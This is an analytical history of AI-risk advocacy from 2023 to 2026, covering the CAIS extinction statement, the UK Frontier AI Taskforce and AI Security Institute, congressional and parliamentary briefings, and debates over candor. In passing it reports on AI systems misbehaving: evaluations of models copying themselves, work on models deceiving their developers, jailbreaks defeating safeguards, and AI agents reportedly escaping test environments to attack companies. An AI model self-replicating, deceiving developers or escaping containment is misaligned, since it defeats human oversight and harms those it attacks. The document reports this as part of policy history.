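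A company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its position, so its chief executive might agree to pause only if every serious competitor does. Collecting signatures can't guarantee that, because a competitor can sign and then carry on. Publicly admitting to a worry is much less risky, and most of the risk disappears once others admit to it too. So it is unsurprising that the laboratories' leaders would sign the extinction statement but not the call for a pause.

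Unlike the CAIS statement, the specific demand had the clear advantage that anybody could check whether it had succeeded. The laboratories did not pause, and a year later the institute itself pointed to their vast investments in training ever larger systems.

### Objections to the statement

Critics quickly noticed how little the signers had said. Meyer (2023) pointed out in Fortune, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance and then signed a text with hardly any. Hendrycks replied that readers of a longer statement might miss the central message and that "people might object to small details".

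This is a good explanation of how CAIS got so many signatures, but it also means that we can infer less from each signature. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed and then wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". If other signers read the sentence as he did, the list made agreement about extinction look stronger than it was. The wording also didn't specify whether signers feared misuse or loss of control, which call for quite different government responses.

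Meyer also objected that the statement committed nobody to anything. He suspected that this had helped attract Altman and Amodei, because signing let them make their technology seem powerful without limiting what they did next. Other critics also alleged a commercial motive. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) wrote that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami, and asked why people who feared it so much kept improving it.

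Hendrycks replied only that he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies that could reduce the risk. That does not answer the objection, although some signers had made proposals elsewhere. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had called for an international AI safety organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman also supported government licenses for the largest models. Signers did not have to support such measures.

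The most persistent complaint was that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Meyer was more worried that AI would gradually damage society, as he believed social media had.

Hendrycks told O'Brien that society could manage present harms while also preparing for later catastrophes. He said nobody was claiming that ChatGPT or GPT-4 posed this kind of danger, and he compared the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who had urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who had signed the statement, whether he was drawing attention away from his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years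 earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) went further. In its newsletter the following week, it supported two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that concentrates on AI's present effects on society. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, from copyright infringement to chemical weapons. The other would let people override an AI system's decisions. CAIS's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* argued that measures against present harms would often make future systems safer too.

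The overlap is weakest for extinction itself. Liability depends on victims going to court after the harm, and an extinction would leave no one alive to sue. Liability for smaller accidents could still make companies more careful. Hendrycks was probably right that a government can work on several problems at once, but Bender's claim was about what people actually focus on. To answer her, CAIS would have needed evidence that coverage of extinction had not displaced coverage of bias or data theft, and its replies did not include any.

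### What followed

Officials responded within days. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, and this time she replied that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. News organizations including the BBC, CNN and Fox News covered the statement.

These responses show that the statement reached people in power, but not that it changed a decision. Britain had announced its AI taskforce more than a month earlier. Jean-Pierre's new tone may reflect the statement's influence, but the questions had also changed. In the spring a reporter had asked whether everyone on Earth would die. By the end of May reporters could ask about a warning from the heads of three leading AI companies, who had met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month.

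CAIS also noted in its newsletter that the government's new AI research plan called for work on the "existential risk" associated with AGI, and presented this as a sign that the White House's attitude was changing rapidly. The White House had released the plan on May 23, a week before the statement, so the statement could not have caused it.

There is better evidence that people found the statement useful. In July, before discussing biological weapons, Amodei reminded senators that he had signed it, to show that he took the risk to humanity seriously. Advocates later brought the statement to meetings in Congress, and it contributed to MIRI's change of strategy. In each case, people could point to others' signatures and spend less time explaining why the subject was respectable.

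It is harder to tell whether the statement ended the pluralistic ignorance that Hendrycks had described. The best test would be to ask AI researchers, before and after May 30, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried. In its newsletter, CAIS instead reported press coverage, official remarks and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed AI threatened humanity's future. The poll measured the public's own opinion, not what researchers believed about one another. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation had also made the subject easier to discuss in the preceding six months, and their effects are hard to separate from the statement's.

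Krueger called 2023 a watershed when he testified in Canada. But he also told the committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to prevent extinction, and that AI companies had meanwhile become powerful enough to make regulation harder.

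## Working inside government: the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

David Krueger, who had proposed the extinction statement, also spent about six months helping to set up a research team inside the British government. The team, which the government named the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, assessed the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models then available. Unlike a Senate witness, the Taskforce's staff worked for the ministers who would decide what to do.

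A government can ask a company to give government researchers access to an unreleased model, and the company has some reason to agree because the government may later regulate it. Officials can also draw on classified intelligence, such as what a hostile group has tried to build and where it got stuck, and they help write the advice ministers act on. Lobbyists and outside advisers rarely have any of these advantages.

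People who join government give up some independence, because they have to work to its policy and can't easily campaign against it. The Taskforce's appointees also had to follow civil service rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs. The Taskforce's chair wrote in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), that Krueger was going back to academia and to "advocacy around AI safety", which is hard to combine with a government post.

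### Ian Hogarth's essay and appointment

The Taskforce began mainly as an economic project. Ministers announced it on April 24, 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They promised "safe AI" but made it responsible for accelerating Britain's capability in foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023), the Taskforce aimed to boost the country's sovereignty and competitiveness and would develop models for public services and the wider economy.

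Earlier that month, the technology investor Ian Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times with a very different message. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) opens with a dinner party in London, where he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth asked whether the researcher shouldn't be warning people.

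Hogarth wrote about "God-like AI" because he thought the abbreviation "AGI" didn't convey the scale of the technology. He meant a superintelligent computer that could learn and develop on its own, understand its surroundings without supervision and transform the world. He conceded that nobody had built one, but objected that a few companies were racing to do so without oversight and without knowing how to do it safely. For a 2021 report, he and a co-author had counted fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2 percent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 percent at OpenAI.

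He was part of the industry he criticized. Since 2014 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including the defense company Helsing and Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. He wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race.

His most drastic proposal was "the Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, where experts trying to build God-like AI would work. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell such a system until it was provably safe. His precedent was CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments run together without a profit motive.

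Hogarth also made requests that officials could act on immediately. He wanted them to question AI executives under oath about their timelines, the security problems they had found and their evidence that they understood their own systems. He thought governments had "a window through 2023" to take control by regulating access to advanced hardware, while laboratories were still waiting for new chips. He expected those chips to let laboratories train models in 2024 with up to 100 times the computing power used for the largest existing models.

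Followers of the discretion norm had feared something close to this. Hogarth was telling the readers of a leading financial newspaper that AGI might be near and that companies were racing to build it. But he also tried to weaken the usual argument for racing. He doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build an AGI that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping, and he thought sanctions on advanced chips would probably keep China behind DeepMind and OpenAI.

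In June the government made Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first but also mentioned the opportunities. Ministers modeled the unit on Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which could make decisions faster than an ordinary department. Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth would divest his AI interests. No public evidence shows that the essay got him the job, but ministers almost certainly knew his views.

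Eleven months later, he took a more official tone in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He restated the main tenets of the government's AI strategy, including the belief that premature or overly broad regulation can damage innovation, and noted that Britain had not yet introduced new legislation. The window he had given in his essay had closed five months earlier. He may have changed his mind, but he also reported to the prime minister and the science secretary as chair, which made it hard for him to write that they had acted too late.

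### The board, the staff and the partners

In its first progress report, on September 7, 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping to prepare the AI Safety Summit.

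People who held to the discretion norm had worried about security officials more than about almost any other group. Now two of the best-known researchers on the dangers of advanced AI sat on a board with the head of an intelligence agency, and the government publicized this. A seat on such a board does not by itself bring access to secrets or a say in policy. But just before the November summit, the government published a discussion paper on AI risk that included previously classified material, a decision Hogarth called unusual.

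When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his doctorate to join and had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, CAIS, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post at Oxford.

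The first partners included RAND, CAIS, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study hacking risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project would help test models' effects on society.

In its second report, on October 30, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced two more partners, Apollo Research and OpenMined, for a total of 11. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model might deceive its developers, was helping the Taskforce study loss of control. OpenMined builds tools for sharing access to models and data. The Taskforce had also hired Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms who had run an ethics team at Twitter.

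| Date of figures | Combined frontier AI experience | Technical researchers | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | None announced |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | Not published | 6 |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Not published | 11 |
| Early 2024 | 168 years | 23 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Not published | Over 30 | Not published |

Hogarth had chosen combined years of experience as his main measure of progress. The measure has some merit, because a department with one doctoral student can't check the work of a large AI company, and the figure shows how quickly the staffing changed. Hiring was also the hardest part of the job. He admitted that the government could not match the industry's pay and had to "compete on mission" instead.

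But a sum of years treats one researcher with ten years of experience as equal to ten people with one year each, who could do quite different work. The published totals also don't show how many people worked full time or what counted as frontier experience. If the 23 technical researchers of early 2024 accounted for the whole total, they averaged a little over seven years each. A team that size gains almost six years of experience every three months just by staying in their jobs, which is a sizable share of the 18-year rise between November and January. Most importantly, the total doesn't measure whether the team had found anything. By May 2024 Hogarth was reporting headcount and completed work instead.

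### Checking the companies' work

Hogarth put researchers inside government because he thought a neutral third party had to test frontier models, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have to delay a product or pay for a fix, so it has a reason not to look too hard. Government researchers have no product to protect, and they may also know more about what attackers want, especially if they can consult the intelligence agencies.

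The Taskforce needed access to companies' models to test them. In June 2023 several large companies promised it early and deeper access. At the end of October, Hogarth wrote that his team was still working with them to secure it. At the summit a few days later, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test new models before and after release. Pre-release testing had begun by February 2024, but the first results the team published, in May, came from models already available to the public.

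This access was voluntary. A company could decide which version of a model to hand over, how much time to allow for testing before launch and whether to switch off the model's safeguards for the test. If the results were alarming, the Taskforce could warn the company and ministers, but it could not itself stop a release. That same September, while his team was working with the Taskforce, Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed to the US Senate that assessors be given that power.

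Many of the examiners had come from the companies whose models they would test, and some partners had worked for those companies. The conflict-of-interest rules deal with the most obvious problems, such as owning shares, but they can't remove the subtler pressure on a team that depends on a company's continued cooperation.

Voluntary testing was still useful because customers and ministers could now learn about a model's weaknesses from someone other than its developer. In the May 2024 results, the researchers reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model break its rules, could defeat the safeguards of the models they tested. But the companies still chose what to submit for testing.

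### The objection to a small, connected network

Some of the same people were involved in the extinction statement, the hearings and the Taskforce. Between May and September 2023, Krueger proposed the statement and joined the Taskforce's work, Dan Hendrycks organized the statement and became a Taskforce partner, and Bengio signed it, testified to the Senate and joined the Taskforce's board. Alstott testified 12 days after the Taskforce named him as a collaborator. An official who read the statement, watched the hearings and then asked the Taskforce for advice might wrongly think that three independent groups agreed.

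In Washington, the criticism was about money. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks (summarized in Fortune, 2023). Fortune called this influence covert and noted the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would steer attention toward long-term risks and away from other concerns. A few days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded new policy groups also had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had made preventing AI catastrophe one of its priorities.

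The Horizon Institute for Public Service trained people with technical backgrounds and helped them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND. Many defenders of these fellows pointed to the government's lack of expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* described Horizon's purpose as bridging the gap between policy and new technology, and named Open Philanthropy as its first funder.

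Britain did lack expertise, having started with one researcher. If Hogarth's count of alignment staff was even roughly right, any government hiring quickly would end up with people who knew each other, so the overlap alone is poor evidence of a plot. But expertise does not settle which problems deserve attention. Researchers will probably want to test first for the problems they have studied, whether that is models deceiving their developers or discrimination in hiring.

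AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, made this objection more carefully than most. It took long-term risks seriously but rejected an exclusive focus on AGI. It argued that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight, received outsized resources because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology.

The Taskforce tried to cover social harms through Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project. Chowdhury had given up her planned role as a research director by February 2024, partly to focus on other projects, but Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, then took charge of the work on AI's effects on society. Yann LeCun, who dismissed talk of extinction, welcomed the new institute because he thought the field badly needed reliable data.

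The complaint about hidden funding applies much less to the Taskforce than to Washington. Hogarth published the names of his board, his partners and his senior recruits, and ministers answered to Parliament for the spending. A congressional fellow whose salary comes from a foundation may give excellent advice, but the lawmaker and voters should know who is paying.

Later critics attacked the same network from the other side. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected that Horizon's fellows had sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists, many of whom favored restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor then advising the White House on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

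According to Fortune (2025), Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Fortune also printed a reply that described the foundation's funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits. The poll does not show that the foundation's spending changed American opinion, because China and the United States differ in many other ways.

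The early critics suspected the network of helping AI companies, while Sacks accused it of turning the public against AI. Both could still be right that a few donors and their grantees had unusual access to government.

### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

After the November 2023 summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director. By May 2024 the institute had released Inspect, free software for testing models, and announced an office in San Francisco. It also supported the first international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired and 30 countries helped to prepare.

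On February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. There is a separate dispute over whether this meant that safety was giving way to security competition.

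On the same day, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, which made it a business partner of a company whose models it also tested. A ministerial statement described the institute's work as "rooted in" its partnerships with companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The institute kept studying loss of control after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although the researchers had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. They also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested.

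One finding relevant to Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons is that nonexperts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may be why the later trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI in laboratory work.

The institute chose to report general trends rather than compare particular models or developers. For certain malicious requests, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, but the report's summary names neither. Leaving out the names may help the institute keep the companies' cooperation, but readers can't tell which company's model was easier to jailbreak.

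## Private briefings and how direct to be

Private briefings, unlike testimony and signed statements, usually leave no record beyond the memories of the people in the room. This gives advisers more freedom to choose how direct to be, meaning how closely what they tell officials matches what they believe. An adviser who expects AI to kill everyone can tell an official exactly that, or can talk about hackers and bioweapons because officials already take those seriously.

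### Akash Wasil's meetings in Congress

The best-documented briefings of 2023 are Akash Wasil's. He had begun working on AI governance at CAIS that March, and he later described the briefings under the name Orpheus in an online conversation with hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He began to wonder how policymakers would react to his ideas while helping CAIS respond to a request for public comments on AI accountability from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

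Before going to Washington, Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk with them. Most thought the work was important and neglected but found the decision confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him explicitly not to do it. Wasil didn't give that person's reason, which may have been the old fear of starting a race or a fear that a newcomer would do the job badly. The trip was Wasil's own idea, and CAIS approved it.

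He started with cold emails and then wrote to many technology staffers at once. His short message mentioned CAIS and his work for the NTIA. The replies led to about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June, mostly with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who usually rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. The meetings were private, but they count as open engagement because he introduced himself as coming from CAIS.

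Wasil usually told staffers that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and then outlined his ideas for the NTIA, which included licenses for developers. After CAIS published the extinction statement, which he had helped draft, he cited that too. Staffers asked him about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

Wasil met less skepticism than he had expected. Many staffers were eager for someone to answer basic questions, and some said they already worried about an AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In about 10 percent of offices, staffers said their member of Congress was very interested and might introduce legislation or play a central part in someone else's. That would be five to seven offices if each meeting was with a different one. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared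 a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

Many of the others seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. They were glad that somebody else was doing so. Staffers also kept asking for draft legislation, which he had not brought.

Wasil had mentioned loss of control, but as part of a longer list of threats and rarely as his main point. He came to regret this, and said he would probably emphasize it more if he were doing the trip again. He also felt that Washington's AI policy culture discouraged him from being direct, although he accepted that some people there would lose influence if they were completely direct.

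All of this is Wasil's own account, and he warned that staffers are polite and would not tell a visitor he had wasted their time. He gave more weight to what they did afterward, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues, but only a minority did these things. The people he met had also chosen to answer an email about AI, so they were probably more interested than those who ignored it.

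Wasil also had no comparison group. During the same two months, staffers could watch Sam Altman testify and read about the extinction statement, and either might have made AI a higher priority for them without a visit from him. The statement came out in the middle of his trip, so he could have compared the meetings before and after it, but he didn't report doing so.

### What officials heard about timelines

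Wasil did not mention telling staffers when AGI might arrive. There is little public evidence of what anyone privately told officials about AGI timelines that year, and some well-known examples are actually about something else.

On February 28, 2023, eight days before his first Senate statement of the year, Jason Matheny spoke to the House intelligence committee in an open panel rather than a private briefing. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) warned of dangers from synthetic biology and AI that he would soon also describe to the Senate. He did not mention AGI or give a date for any of the dangers.

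Matheny made six requests of the intelligence agencies, including that they give both technologies higher priority, recruit hundreds of leading private-sector experts who could obtain security clearances, and study foreign developers' infrastructure, investments and supply chains. These steps would also make the agencies more likely to notice another country's progress toward AGI, whether or not he intended that.

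Fox News reported that Dario Amodei told senators in July that Anthropic had briefed government officials on its study of AI and biological weapons, and that all of them had found the results "disquieting". His public estimate of two to three years was for biological attacks, not AGI. The content of the briefings is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials also heard an estimate for AGI.

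Companies still brief lawmakers in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic met members of a House committee in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Afterward, Representative Andrew Garbarino praised partnerships that would help protect American AI development from adversaries like China. His statement shows what he wanted the public to hear about the meeting, but he may already have held that view.

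Senators discussed the likelihood of catastrophe more openly among invited guests. On December 6, 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". They invited sixteen people, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that Schumer opened by asking the participants for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The newsletter did not give their answers.

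A probability of doom is hard to act on without a timeline. Suppose a participant had answered 10 percent. If that risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, it is about 1 percent a year. If it is spread over a century, it is about 0.1 percent a year, and an official might reasonably leave the problem to a successor.

The forum also heard from skeptics. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" and compared the alarm to earlier fears that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But because experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers could not know who was right, she proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.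 Officials could set it up without accepting anyone's timeline for AGI.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI later briefed politicians far more systematically. It wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez (2025), describes meeting more than 70 parliamentarians from the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and mid-May 2025.

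Like Wasil, she relied heavily on cold emails, found her listeners eager to ask basic questions, and warned that they were too polite for their compliments to mean much. She therefore asked each one to support a public statement on AI, and about one in three did. A signature is better evidence than a friendly meeting because anyone can check it and the politician may have to defend it.

| | Wasil, 2023 | ControlAI to May 2025 | ControlAI to May 2026 |
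|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | US congressional staff | UK parliamentarians | UK parliamentarians |
| Size | About 50–70 meetings | Over 70 parliamentarians, plus 8 meetings with staff alone | Over 160 meetings |
| Main danger presented | Global security risks | Extinction | Extinction from superintelligence |
| Request | Reactions to licensing ideas | Support for a public statement | Support for the same campaign |
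| Result | About 10% of offices considering legislation; about 4 strong allies | About 1 in 3 signed | 125 signed in all; about 48.5% of those not already supporters when they met ControlAI |

The figures for 2026 come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its writers disclosed that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and much of their data came from ControlAI. They found that ControlAI had recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, gaining 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they considered the closest match, gained about 45 a year.

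More than a third of those 125 supporters must have signed without being persuaded in a briefing. Even if all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, a 48.5 percent success rate would produce only about 78 signatures.

García Martínez gave a likely explanation in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, because few of their colleagues had signed. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. This resembles Granovetter's model, in which people wait for others to act before acting themselves. But AI was also becoming more prominent in those months, and García Martínez acknowledged that deepfakes and the pace of AI development had helped.

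The success is also weaker evidence of lawmakers' tolerance for blunt language than it first seems. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026. The statement, however, attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives. The signatories themselves warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation. A cautious MP could accept all that without believing that extinction was likely.

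García Martínez also deliberately relied on the experts' authority in meetings. She found that politicians tended to doubt a claim about extinction from an adviser they didn't know, but the list of people who signed the 2023 statement made them curious. She also explained how AI systems work before talking about systems that deceive their developers. ControlAI spoke more directly about a ban on superintelligence only after parliamentarians were familiar with the problem.

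ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In the United States, it asks outright for a global ban and opposes measures that it thinks don't address the main problem, such as a moratorium on data centers.

The British campaign eventually produced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to neutralize or get around human authorities, which makes loss of control central to the bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described their proposal as part of a wider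 movement.

More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill is unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13, because it lacks government support. The briefings were not the only reason for lawmakers' interest, since the bill followed a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real companies.

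ControlAI had mostly briefed people who do not run the government. The comparison with other campaigns found about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

### Lying, omitting and choosing an emphasis

Late in 2023 the AI company Conjecture accused many people in AI safety of lying about their views. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ thought "lying" was the wrong word for much of this but agreed the field had a problem with openness. Habryka was the more critical of the two. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to people who worked with government. Both also had doubts about Conjecture's own honesty, though that would not make its criticism wrong.

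An adviser who believes extinction is likely but tells an official that it is very unlikely is lying. OliviaJ also disliked a subtler version, in which someone who thinks catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely says only that there is "some chance" of it. That statement is true, but it misleads the official about what the speaker believes.

Habryka objected to people who asked others not to mention their beliefs about AI or their connections to effective altruism. OliviaJ was more tolerant of omission. She thought effective altruists faced some unfair stigma and could reasonably avoid raising the connection themselves, as long as they answered honestly when asked and did not ask others to play it down.

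Wasil chose what to emphasize in his meetings, mentioning loss of control but spending most of the time on broader security risks. A staffer who later read his full views might be surprised by how much loss of control worried him, but would see that he had not hidden it.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular answer is an omission. Habryka described an exchange in which a senator had already raised "apocalyptic risks" from AI and asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered, "I don't know." Habryka saw this as an attempt to obscure Matheny's beliefs. But many experts could honestly say the same, and Russell declined to give senators a date. Matheny's answer would be an omission if he had a rough estimate and chose to withhold it, but Habryka's account does not establish that he did.

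Tone can also mislead. OliviaJ criticized the standard line that AI has immense potential and immense risks, so governments must balance innovation and safety. She thought it did not sound like something a person would say if they feared that everyone might die, though she did not consider it a lie. An official who hears it may treat AI as one of many issues that require balance.

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* records that OliviaJ disliked asking people to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but leaned toward approving of such requests when the fear was that governments would speed up AI development. So even after ChatGPT, someone who wanted more honesty in AI policy could still see merit in the old norm of discretion.

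### The argument for candor

The argument for greater directness is that officials can act only on what people tell them, that softened messages lead to weaker policy, and that officials stop trusting anyone they discover has concealed something from them. The usual reply is that officials learn nothing from a message so blunt that they refuse to hear the speaker out.

British lawmakers seem to depend on what visitors tell them about AI. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 percent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with the technology. An MP usually has three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. One parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building an AI system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Someone who believes that is unlikely to work out the danger from hints. Intelligence agencies depend less on visitors because they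 have their own analysts.

But being direct doesn't help if officials stop listening. OliviaJ had heard secondhand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staffers told her the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence. ControlAI had received similar warnings about the word "extinction", but they turned out to be wrong, at least for a statement that attributed the word to experts.

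The disagreement depends on the share of offices that keep listening and the share of those that understand loss of control. Bluntness informs more offices when the product of these shares is higher for a blunt adviser than for a cautious one. Suppose each adviser approaches 100 offices. The cautious one keeps the attention of 90 and gets 10 percent of them to understand, which makes nine offices. The blunt one keeps the attention of only 40 but gets 30 percent of them to understand, which makes 12. If only 20 had kept listening to the blunt adviser, six would have understood, fewer than the cautious adviser's nine.

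Nobody has measured these quantities by giving similar offices different versions of the same briefing. The calculation also leaves out effects on other advocates, who may find officials warier or easier to talk to after a blunt briefing. OliviaJ thought loud warnings before ChatGPT might well have caused the backlash people feared.

MIRI has tried being blunt in public. In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a very candid opinion piece for Time, which prompted questions at a White House press briefing, probably the one where Karine Jean-Pierre laughed. That December, Schumer invited MIRI's chief executive to his forum. Candor had evidently not shut MIRI out, but MIRI was well known and its subject had suddenly become fashionable, so an unknown adviser might not get the same treatment.

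MIRI's 2024 communications strategy centers on its fear that ordinary political bargaining would weaken most legislation into ineffective compromises. MIRI wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws if, and only if, they understand that smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children.

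How much of the argument officials need to accept depends on the policy. A senator who feared only bioweapons could support Amodei's safety tests, but would have much less reason to shut down frontier AI everywhere. MIRI, which wants that shutdown, therefore needs officials to accept the full argument, while someone seeking compulsory tests may not.

Understanding the danger may not be enough to make people act, either. Wasil met staffers who seemed sincerely afraid of extinction but did not intend to work on it. After one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, she began to bring up specific next steps earlier in her briefings. Sobel's bill shows that a direct campaign can put a strong measure before Parliament, but the government can still refuse to support it.

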